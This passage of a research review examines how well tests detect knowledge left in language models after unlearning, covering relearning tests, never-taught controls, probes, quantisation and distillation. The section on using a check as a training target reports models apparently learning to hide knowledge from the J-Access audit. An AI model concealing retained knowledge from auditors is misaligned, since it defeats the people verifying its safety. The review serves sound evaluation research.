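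A model with no trace of the facts would still have a recovery rate above zero, because guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. If the original model scored 60%, for example, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% would then mean a score of about 53%, much closer to the original 60% than to the 25% expected from guessing.

For the invented birthdays, the recovery rate was again high for RMU, but below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its accuracy on V never exceeded 31.2%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, that corresponds to a recovery rate of just over 31%, so gradient difference and training on wrong answers came close to what would be expected of a model that never learned the birthdays.

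Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a short fine-tuning run are stored more superficially than facts learned in pretraining, and are easier to remove. Benchmarks that use invented facts, such as TOFU, may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is for pretrained knowledge.

The birthday result also shows how sensitive the test is to its data. In an earlier version of the dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the forgotten information. Deeb and Roger found the duplicates after a reviewer's question. When they replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and wrong answers.

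They also checked that the test can find birthdays that are known to be hidden. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half. Unlearning left the weights that had learned the birthdays unchanged but lowered accuracy on the forget set to 35%. Retraining brought it back to 83%.

### The never-taught control

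Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, showed that the test can mislead without a comparison model that never learned the facts. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and used Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed. After they fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, it did significantly better on the others. Phi-1.5 had no knowledge of these authors to recover, so it must have learned patterns that the questions shared. An auditor who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model could easily mistake it for evidence of stored knowledge.

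Multiple-choice questions are especially prone to this problem because fine-tuning can teach a model shortcuts to the right answer even if it teaches nothing about the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. For about 32% of these questions, three language models all picked the right option without seeing the question.

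The remedy is to give a never-taught model exactly the same fine-tuning and subtract its improvement:

excess recovery = gain of the unlearned model − gain of the never-taught model

If fine-tuning raises held-out accuracy from 30% to 55% in the unlearned model and from 25% to 40% in a model that was never taught the knowledge, only 10 points of the unlearned model's 25-point gain count as evidence that something remained, because the never-taught model gained 15 points without any prior knowledge to recover.

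Kaleem included such a control in the experiment on invented people's birth cities. After fine-tuning on half of the forgotten people, the unlearned versions of Qwen3-0.6B improved more on the other half than the never-taught model did. The AUROC for telling an unlearned model from the never-taught one by this gain was 0.58 to 0.61 for NPO and 0.82 for RMU. The evidence of leftover knowledge in this model is therefore much clearer for RMU than for NPO.

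In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) also gave a retrained reference model the same fine-tuning as their unlearned TOFU models. They counted an answer as revived if its overlap with the correct text rose from below half of the original model's level to at least half. The settings of an unlearning method mattered as much as the choice of method. Fine-tuning revived 2.5% of held-out answers in one group of gradient-difference models and 80% in another. For RMU, the figures were 0% and 69.5%, so a result for one RMU model is weak evidence about RMU in general.

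### Relearning from harmless text

The fine-tuning data doesn't have to come from the forget set. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used the term "benign relearning" for cases where a model recovers knowledge after fine-tuning on text that doesn't contain the answers being tested. In one experiment, they trained a model to forget material about Harry Potter, then fine-tuned it on passages that never mentioned "Hermione" or "Granger", and it began to name Hermione Granger again. In another, a model recovered the title of an invented author's book after training on questions about the author's other work.

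Hu and colleagues report that relearning succeeded in more than 70% of attempts when the unlearning had been light, and less often when it had been heavier. On TOFU, success fell after about 40 steps of relearning, so a tester who checks only the final model could miss an earlier recovery. They also report that fine-tuning on general public text revived answers to questions about hazardous biology.

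Łucki and colleagues found a similar weakness in RMU the same year. According to Feng and colleagues, RMU reduced a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, and brief fine-tuning on retained material brought it back to 62.4%. So little harmless training could hardly have taught the model that much biology, though it could have taught it something about the format.

Later studies disagree about what makes harmless text effective. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, attributed recovery mainly to how closely the text's topic matched the forgotten material. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, point out that *BLUR*'s sets of related text differed in size, so some models received more training steps than others. When they equalised the steps and recorded each model's best score, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In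 the Harry Potter test, meaningless filler text worked about as well as text about the books.

Sentence structure may matter more than topic in bringing back forgotten knowledge, according to a test on TOFU that used questions asking for an author's full name. One group of models was fine-tuned on other questions about the same authors. Another was fine-tuned on questions in the same form, "What is the full name of the author born in…", about different authors whom the model was meant to remember. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors brought back none of the forgotten names, even though many of those questions contained the names. The questions with the same form brought the names back within a few steps.

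The reason seems to be that unlearning had suppressed stock phrases such as "The full name of the author is" more than the names. Fine-tuning on other authors restored the phrase, and the name followed. The phrase does not contain a name like Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, so this is good evidence that the model still stored the name. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues reworded the forget questions in many ways before unlearning, the names did not return after 50 steps of gradient ascent.

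Knowledge can also return without training. Song and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, where storing an unlearned model's weights at lower numerical precision (quantisation) restored much of the lost knowledge. Unlearning often changes each weight only slightly, and rounding can undo the change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3 at one decimal place.

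Rounding the weights is in one respect clearer evidence than fine-tuning. It gives the model no new text from which to learn a fact or a question format, so any answers that return must come from the weights. But an unlearning method could pass this test by making larger changes to the weights, and those changes might still only suppress the knowledge.

### Filtered data and distilled models

If relearning tests detect stored knowledge, models that never acquired it should learn it more slowly during fine-tuning than models edited to remove it. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out documents related to biological threats. On the WMDP biology questions that models could not answer from the options alone, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the two filtered models scored about 34%. The filtered models still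 beat the 25% expected from guessing, so either some relevant knowledge got through the filter or the questions allowed shortcuts.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the filtered subject. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of existing methods applied after training. Because the models are fine-tuned on that subject, the test measures how slowly they learn it, and any improvement could be new learning.

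Their test with ordinary Wikipedia text is more informative about storage. Fine-tuning on this text left the filtered models' scores on the biology questions unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its activations on unwanted text. The filtered models were never taught the biology in pretraining, so they provide a control that most studies of pretrained knowledge lack. Since they learned nothing relevant from the Wikipedia text, the knowledge that returned in the circuit-broken models had probably never been removed.

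A model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. The filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked whether one could get similar resistance without filtering all the training data. They trained a small bilingual model on English and Korean text and a small reference model on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to reproduce the reference's output probabilities on both languages until the outputs almost matched. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the reference did. The same happened with models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Matching the reference's outputs almost perfectly had not made the models' weights equivalent.

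A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference. In this method, called distillation, a new model (the student) is trained on another model's outputs. The student receives none of the old weights, so it can learn only what the outputs reveal. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore applied unlearning to a model, then distilled it into a fresh network. The students relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than the unlearned models they copied, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The slowdown was smaller when unlearning had left more of the skill in the outputs.

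Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of replacing it:

θ_new = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

Here N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old weights to discard. Distillation then repairs the damage. A larger α made relearning slower but required more distillation.

| | Filtering | Unlearning, then distillation |
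|---|---|---|
| Main models | 6.9 billion parameters | 100 million and 300 million parameters |
| Longest relearning test | 10,000 steps, about 300 million tokens | 500 steps, about 8 million tokens |
| Resistance to relearning | More than ten times that of existing methods applied after training | At the strongest setting, equal to retraining on perfectly filtered data |
| Cost | Training from scratch, plus under 1% for filtering | 60–80% of the computation for retraining |

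The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the models, subjects and amounts of fine-tuning differ. The evidence for distillation is also weaker on larger models. On Gemma-2-2B, noise and distillation made hazardous knowledge slower to return, but MMLU accuracy fell by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues attribute this to too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much data as the model was originally trained on.

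### What relearning leaves undecided

A relearning test that recovers nothing rules out recovery only with the data, settings and number of steps the testers tried. Deeb and Roger had to search an unusually wide range of settings to overcome RepNoise, a method designed to make fine-tuning harder. They eventually recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. If they had stopped searching earlier, they might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

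Feng and colleagues found that relearning usually took fewer examples when their format matched the one used for unlearning. A tester who doesn't know that format may see slower relearning and wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone.

Even an exhaustive search can fail if a model suppresses each fact separately. In the toy example, the two landmarks shared a readout, so repairing it for one landmark also repaired it for the other. If each landmark had its own readout, training on Pike Place Market would leave the Space Needle's readout at (0, 0), and the test would miss an intact fact. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this limit.

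Fast relearning also has more than one possible explanation. The bilingual model might learn Korean quickly because it still encodes Korean grammar, or because it retains more general features that help with any Korean text. Both would be left over from the Korean training data, but unlearning was meant to remove only the grammar. Comparison with a model never trained on Korean cannot separate these explanations, because that model has neither the grammar nor the general features.

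The problem is smaller for independent facts, since knowing about birthdays in general doesn't reveal the year a particular invented person was born. Deeb and Roger's test doesn't extend to skills such as programming, because it is hard to divide a skill into parts that don't help in learning one another.

Their definition of removal suggests a stricter control for facts. One could teach two models about the same invented people, with different birth years in each, and then apply the same unlearning to both. Next, one would retrain both models on a second group of people, using the same birth years for both models. The two models should have similar general features left, so if each was still more likely to give the years it was originally taught for the first group, those facts must have survived in its weights.

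## Testing the checks themselves

A check for leftover knowledge can miss facts that a model still stores or report facts that the model never had. Researchers measure these errors by running checks on models whose internal state they already know. Lee, Kim and Jo did this for the Unlearning Depth Score and 19 other metrics, using models that had learned the facts and models that hadn't. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) makes the same comparison for models that process images as well as text, then tests whether quantising the models changes the results. Neither comparison includes a model known to store the facts without outputting them.

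### Facts present, absent or suppressed

Kaleem's study of November 2026 includes that third kind. It uses 156 invented people, each born in one of 12 cities whose names are single tokens. The models had to forget the birth cities of 48 people and remember those of 60 others. The models never learned the cities of the remaining 48, who served as controls. Kaleem ran the experiment on GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers, and on Qwen3-0.6B, which has 596 million parameters and 28 layers.

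Three kinds of model serve as anchors, meaning fixed points for judging the checks:

- The present anchor learned all 108 cities and answers nearly every question about them correctly.
- The absent anchor is the never-taught control. It had the same training without the 48 people to be forgotten.
- The suppressed anchors started as the present anchor and then went through NPO with their lower layers frozen. In some, NPO could change only the last layer, and in others the last quarter of the layers.

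The frozen layers still encode whatever they encoded in the present anchor. This doesn't prove that they encode the cities, because the upper layers could have stored some of them. But when 27 of 28 layers are frozen, there is little room for the facts anywhere else.

To compare models at similar levels of forgetting and damage, Kaleem used only those that answered at most 15% of the forget questions correctly, kept at least 80% of their accuracy on the retained people, and had a perplexity on ordinary sentences at most 1.2 times the original. The suppressed anchors met these fixed limits easily, but ordinary methods, which can change more of the network, often did not. Gradient difference never met them, and RMU met them only on Qwen3 after longer training. On Qwen3, NPO needed a looser perplexity limit of 1.35, which Kaleem set after the first attempt failed.

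### Which checks found the suppressed facts

Each check gives every forgotten person a score. The AUROC compares these scores with the absent anchor's, and 0.5 is again chance. Questions about the cities, including versions Kaleem reworded, produced AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.58 for the suppressed anchors. The internal checks did much better. The table also shows the same checks' results on models unlearned in the ordinary way.

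| Check | Suppressed anchors | NPO, GPT-2 | NPO, Qwen3 | RMU, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.81–0.89 | 0.52–0.61 (all probed layers) | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, peak in middle layers | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Gain from relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

Kaleem scored both the probes and the relearning test only on people held out of the training. Kaleem also ran the probe and lens tests on two more absent anchors, trained from different random seeds, and their AUROCs stayed close to 0.5. The relearning test has no such baseline because Kaleem ran it on only one absent anchor.

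A fourth check failed because the distance an activation moves doesn't show whether the movement removed the city. The check counted a change as specific to the forgotten facts if the activations for forgotten people had moved at least 1.5 times as far as those for the controls. Kaleem tried this rule on activations from which LEACE had removed all linear information about the cities. On GPT-2, the ratio was between 1.08 and 1.40 in every layer, so the rule rejected a known removal. On Qwen3, it accepted the last layer of a suppressed anchor, with a ratio of 1.60, although the 27 layers below were unchanged.

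Known cases can also expose mistakes in the software. In an earlier version of the study, the program gave GPT-2 the wrong positions for shorter prompts when it processed several prompts at once. As a result, a model that had learned every city scored only 38% on the cities due to be removed later. Correcting the mistake raised the score to 100%, and Kaleem had to select all the models again.

Attempts to extract knowledge with optimised prompts should also be tested on known cases, because a prompt can supply answers that the model doesn't have. Feng and colleagues estimate that a prefix of 100 tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of about 32,000, can carry roughly 1,500 bits, slightly more than the 1,430 bits needed to specify the answers to 55% of WMDP's biology questions. An optimised prefix raised the score of a model that had not undergone unlearning from 39.9% to 53.8% on these questions.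 A similar rise in an unlearned model would therefore be weak evidence that forgotten knowledge had returned.

### How a probe and a relearning test can both be right

The probes cannot distinguish Qwen3 edited with RMU from a model that never learned the cities, but the relearning test separates the two with an AUROC of 0.82.

Kaleem reports the same disagreement for NPO, but the evidence is weaker. On Qwen3, the last-layer probe gave 0.57 to 0.62 and relearning gave 0.58 to 0.61, which is practically the same. With 48 people per model, chance alone can easily move an AUROC by 0.1. Kaleem also rescaled the average scores so that the absent anchor is 0 and a reference anchor is 1. NPO then scored at most 0.11 on the probes and between 0.70 and 0.84 on relearning. But Kaleem acknowledges that this scale becomes unstable for relearning when the anchors' own gains barely differ.

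Even when the two checks really disagree, both may be sound. Suppose a network stores +1 for landmarks in Seattle and −1 for landmarks in Paris. It multiplies the stored number by a shared weight g to produce the hidden state that an auditor probes. Unlearning sets g to 0, and fine-tuning on other landmarks sets it back to 1.

| Model | Stored for Space Needle, Eiffel Tower | g | Hidden states | Hidden states after fine-tuning |
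|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1, −1 | 1 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
| Unlearned | +1, −1 | 0 | 0, 0 | +1, −1 |
| Never taught these two | 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Before fine-tuning, no probe could distinguish the unlearned model's hidden states from those of the never-taught model. The information is missing from these activations but present in the weights. A probe placed before the multiplication would still find it.

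Something like this probably happened with RMU. Kaleem let RMU change only the MLP layers in blocks 18 to 20, counting from 0, so the first 18 blocks still worked exactly as in the present anchor. The reported probes read block 21 and the last block, both after the changes. The logit lens, which covered the middle of the network, showed a partial trace of the fact. In effect, this RMU model is another suppressed anchor, with the fact hidden earlier in the network, and relearning was the more accurate check.

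This explanation doesn't cover NPO, which could change every layer. Kaleem suggests that the weights may still be close to those that held the facts, even when the activations no longer carry a linear signal. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found supporting evidence in image classifiers. They made a network forget unusual pictures of aeroplanes, which reduced its accuracy on them to about 50%. For several unlearning methods, fine-tuning on the retained pictures alone brought that accuracy back to nearly 100%. A network retrained without the forgotten pictures stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the retained pictures hadn't taught it to recognise the forgotten ones.

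The networks that recovered most easily were usually those whose weights had moved the least from their original values. When Siddiqui and colleagues deliberately pushed the weights further away, recovery became much harder, which suggests that distance itself helps prevent recovery. Pushing the weights further also lowered accuracy on new pictures. However, distance alone can't prove removal, because the weights can move far in directions unrelated to the forgotten pictures.

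Probes and relearning can also give different results because the probes read only the last token of the prompt. A fact could remain at the person's name, where the model looks it up, without reaching the last token. Kaleem's experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from the one about nearby weights.

These results come from two small models and 48 one-word facts per model. Longer answers and facts learned in pretraining may behave differently. The suppressed anchors also cover only one case, knowledge hidden in unchanged lower layers. A check that detects knowledge there may miss it elsewhere, as the probes apparently did with RMU.

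### Answers less likely than if the model had never learned them

One simpler measurement, the log-probability of the correct city, flagged every unlearned model in Kaleem's study. It is measured in nats, and each drop of one nat makes the answer about 2.7 times less likely. The absent anchor averaged −9.0 nats on GPT-2 and −11.4 on Qwen3. Every unlearned model scored far lower, which is known as over-suppression or over-forgetting. The table gives the average difference from the absent anchor.

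| Model | People to be forgotten | Controls that no model learned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, suppressed anchors | −18.6 to −36.8 | −10.0 to −14.1 |
| GPT-2, NPO | −23.7 to −26.5 | −15.9 to −16.8 |
| Qwen3, suppressed anchors | −57.7 to −60.8 | −13.4 to −21.4 |
| Qwen3, NPO | −23.2 to −46.1 | −10.0 to −14.6 |
| Qwen3, RMU | −7.8 | −1.2 |

Part of the drop is general damage, because NPO also lowered the probability of cities for people no model had learned about. But the drop was larger for the forgotten people in every case.

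The formula for NPO helps explain why it overshoots. Its push on the log-probability of an answer, relative to the push at the start, is

push = 2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ), where r = p/p₀

Kaleem set β to 0.1. If the original model was almost certain of the answer, r is close to the answer's current probability. When the answer's log-probability falls to −11.4 nats, the level of the absent anchor on Qwen3, rᵝ is about 0.32 and the push still has about 48% of its initial strength. The push falls to 2% only at about −46 nats. The loss does not specify the level that a never-taught model would have.

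Some methods try to stop earlier. For classifiers, *FaLW* (2026) compares the probability the model gives to a forgotten example's label with the probabilities it gives to the same label on unseen examples of that class. It treats a much lower probability on the forgotten example as over-forgetting.

Over-suppression is good evidence that a model differs from one that never learned the fact, but weaker evidence that it still stores the fact. The averages don't show whether unlearning singled out each person's true city or made every city unlikely for that person. If it singled out the true city, the model must still encode which city that is, but that information now makes the model less likely to give it as the answer. If it made all the cities unlikely, the drop might show only whose facts the training targeted. Comparing the true city with the 11 false ones would help distinguish these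 two cases.

The measurement also can't distinguish suppression from erasure, because its AUROC was between 0.10 and 0.17 for both the suppressed anchors and the ordinary methods. Its advantage is that it needs only output probabilities, although it still requires training a never-taught model for comparison.

### When the retrained reference fails the test

The gap of 2.82 nats that Kaleem cites from another study as the same phenomenon runs in the opposite direction. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) measured loss, which falls as an answer becomes more likely. The unlearned models they examined closely matched a retrained reference on the wordings used in training, but on new wordings, the loss for forgotten facts was 2.82 nats below the never-learned level. These answers were therefore too likely, which means some knowledge remained.

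The same study does have a result like Kaleem's. Gradient ascent and NPO raised the loss on forgotten facts far above the reference's level, even after Yang and Yeung had tried 32 combinations of settings. Methods designed to restore the model's earlier predictions ended up about twice as close to the reference. An unlearned model's loss can therefore be too low or too high compared with that of a model never taught the facts, and a check that only tests whether the answers are too likely will not detect a loss that is too high.

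Yang and Yeung also tested their own checks. They taught nine small models four facts to be forgotten and four to be retained, using five random seeds for each model. For each of these 45 cases, they also retrained a reference model to serve as the standard for successful unlearning. One proposed certificate required a loss of at most 0.5 on the retained facts, along with two other conditions. The reference met all three conditions in only one case. Even the model that had learned every fact met the condition on retained facts in only four cases. Nearly all the unlearned models failed this test too, but this was due more to the thresholds than to the models.

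Retraining is noisy. When Yang and Yeung repeated it, the loss on individual facts typically shifted by up to about 0.9 nats, and by up to 2.9 nats in the noisiest model family. A check therefore shouldn't require a closer match to a retrained model than two retrained models have with each other.

Another of their checks, which they call a screen, worked better. For each fact, it calculates

change = loss in the unlearned model − loss in the model before it learned any of the facts

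The screen then compares the changes for forgotten facts with those for similar facts that no model ever learned. If the forgotten facts have significantly lower values, it rejects the model. On test models with known histories, the screen rejected the model that retained the facts in all 45 cases and accepted the reference model in 44.

The test needs enough comparison facts to be able to reject a model. With four forgotten facts and four comparison facts, there are 70 ways to choose which four rank lowest, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. Yang and Yeung tested up to 20 unlearned models together and therefore needed a p-value of 0.05/20 = 0.0025 to reject the first one. The test could never reject a model, however much the model remembered. With 16 comparison facts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4,845, or about 0.0002, and the test rejected 498 of 820 models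 instead of none.

Passing the screen is still weak evidence of erasure. Only 28% of the 322 models that passed were close enough to the never-learned level to count as equivalent. Yang and Yeung also built models that kept all their knowledge but blocked the answers at the output. In 12 of the 45 cases, such a model passed every check based on predictions alone. Yang and Yeung expect a relearning test to detect these models, because the knowledge would return almost immediately.

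The comparison facts must also be as hard to guess as the forgotten ones. On TOFU, the retrained reference had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 on the forgotten answers, because it could infer much of their wording from the retained authors. The loss on new questions was about 8, so the screen rejected every unlearned model. Yang and Yeung prove that, under certain assumptions, a method without access to the reference can reliably choose a well-unlearned model only if its measurements determine the reference's level of forgetting. Those measurements may not determine it when a model can infer the forgotten facts from retained text.

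### J-Access and the risk of recovery

Song and colleagues asked whether an internal check can predict what will happen to a model later. Their score, J-Access, published in August 2026, uses the Jacobian lens to look for forgotten knowledge that the model doesn't express. It works as follows:

1. Ask a question that involves a forgotten author but doesn't contain the answer. Leave out questions for which the model states the forgotten association.
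2. Apply the lens to a range of middle and late layers. Count the association as accessible if one of its tokens, usually part of the author's name, ranks in the top ten at any of these layers and the chosen positions.
3. Calculate the share of accessible associations, A, and compare it with the original model and the retrained reference:

J-Access = (A_unlearned − A_reference) / (A_original − A_reference)

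If the shares are 60% for the unlearned model, 20% for the reference and 80% for the original, the score is (60 − 20)/(80 − 20), or about 0.67. A score of 0 means the unlearned model matches the reference, and a score of 1 means it matches the original.

The team applied the audit to 398 publicly available models, each of which had been through one of eight unlearning methods on TOFU. 85% of the models had more access than the reference, and for 73% the difference was statistically significant. The median score was 0.69, so the typical model had closed less than a third of the gap. As a control, the team ran the audit on similar authors that the models had never seen, and the signal disappeared. Refitting the lens after unlearning made little difference. The scores also agreed fairly well with the Unlearning Depth Score, with a rank correlation of −0.72, which is negative because a high depth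 score means more erasure.

The 398 models include many settings of each method, so the 85% doesn't measure how often a carefully chosen model fails. The share of models with more access than the reference ranged from 46% for NPO to 100% for two other methods. NPO's median score of 0 doesn't establish complete removal, because Kaleem found that NPO could push an answer below the never-taught level in the middle layers of a model that still relearned it somewhat faster. The Jacobian lens can also miss simple facts that a model has learned, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

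To test whether J-Access predicts recovery, Song and colleagues fine-tuned some of the models on some forgotten authors and measured recovery on others, with the retrained reference as a control. They counted the steps until the average probability of the held-out answers reached half its original level. Models with higher J-Access needed fewer steps, with a rank correlation of −0.70. The correlation between J-Access and the share of answers revived beyond the reference's share was 0.35. This second correlation rose to 0.45 among models unlearned by the same method, so differences between methods don't fully explain it.

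Among models that had passed a basic test of forgetting, though, the correlation with revived answers was only 0.18. An auditor most needs an internal check for these models, since an auditor can identify the others by questioning them.

J-Access could not predict which answers would return. Its AUROC for individual answers was 0.504, about the same as guessing. The team had fixed in advance whether a high or low score should predict recovery. Without that condition, the AUROC was 0.555. The best alternative, the answer's probability before fine-tuning, reached 0.582. None of these would be much use for judging whether a particular record is safe.

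Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning mostly disables a retrieval route that many facts share. Fine-tuning on a few authors reopens the route, and the details of that fine-tuning determine which other facts come back first. The toy model is similar, because the size of its shared weight g affects all the landmarks together. Measurement error might also explain part of the result. Random errors in the readings for single answers can cancel out when a score averages many answers, so the readings can be informative about a model even if they are useless for a single fact.

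### Using a check as a training target

If low J-Access goes with slower recovery, it seems natural to train models for low J-Access. Song and colleagues tried this by adding a penalty on the score to an unlearning objective, with three random seeds for each penalty strength. The table compares the results with models from other methods, which were not trained against the score. "Deep" and "shallow" refer to settings with high and low Unlearning Depth Scores, and utility is TOFU's measure of the abilities a model has kept.

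| Model | J-Access | Unlearning Depth Score | Utility | Answers revived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 28.3% |
| Moderate penalty | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 34.7% |
| Strong penalty | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 38.7% |
| Gradient difference, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 2.5% |
| Gradient difference, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 80.0% |
| RMU, deep | 0.05 | 0.99 | not given | 0.0% |
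| RMU, shallow | 0.59 | 0.17 | not given | 69.5% |
| DPO with "I don't know" | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 2.0% |

In models trained without the J-Access penalty, a low J-Access score went with little recovery. This pattern did not hold under the penalty, which lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.55 while the share of revived answers rose from 28.3% to 38.7%. The depth of erasure hardly changed.

Song and colleagues conclude that the model learned to hide its knowledge from the audit. The figures fit that explanation, but the penalty could also have made the rest of the unlearning objective less effective. The drop in J-Access was modest, and utility also fell. Under either explanation, anyone choosing by the score alone would have picked the model that recovered most.

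The Unlearning Depth Score didn't fail in the same way, but nobody in this experiment trained against it. It can also miss incomplete erasure. The model with the moderate penalty scored 0.78, just above the 0.77 cut-off that Lee, Kim and Jo proposed for calling a model erased, yet more than a third of the tested answers returned. The DPO model scored only slightly higher, at 0.81, but almost none of the answers returned.

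Training against internal measurements can work. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses probes for harmfulness and dishonesty to train models to behave better. With fixed probes, the penalty fell to zero, but the models remained about as willing to help with harmful requests as they were early in training, with harmfulness scores above 0.40. When the researchers kept refitting the probes to the changing model, harmful answers became much rarer. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-14B, honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

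This success doesn't carry over directly to unlearning, because the goals differ. After training, new linear probes could still detect harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, about as well as in the original models. The researchers saw this as an advantage because others could still monitor the model. In unlearning, the same result would be a failure, because the information is supposed to be gone. The closest equivalent in unlearning is PARS, which trains against decoders and had almost no advantage over NPO once researchers sampled many answers.

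A check can become less useful even if it is never part of a loss function. Developers often train many versions of a model and keep the one with the best score, which also favours versions that do well on the check for the wrong reasons. Yang and Yeung found that, in 15 of their cases, the versions that best matched the reference on familiar wordings were, on average, 5.17 nats away from it on new wordings. To keep their final test independent, they wrote a separate set of question templates, did not use it for training or selection, and scored the models on it only once.
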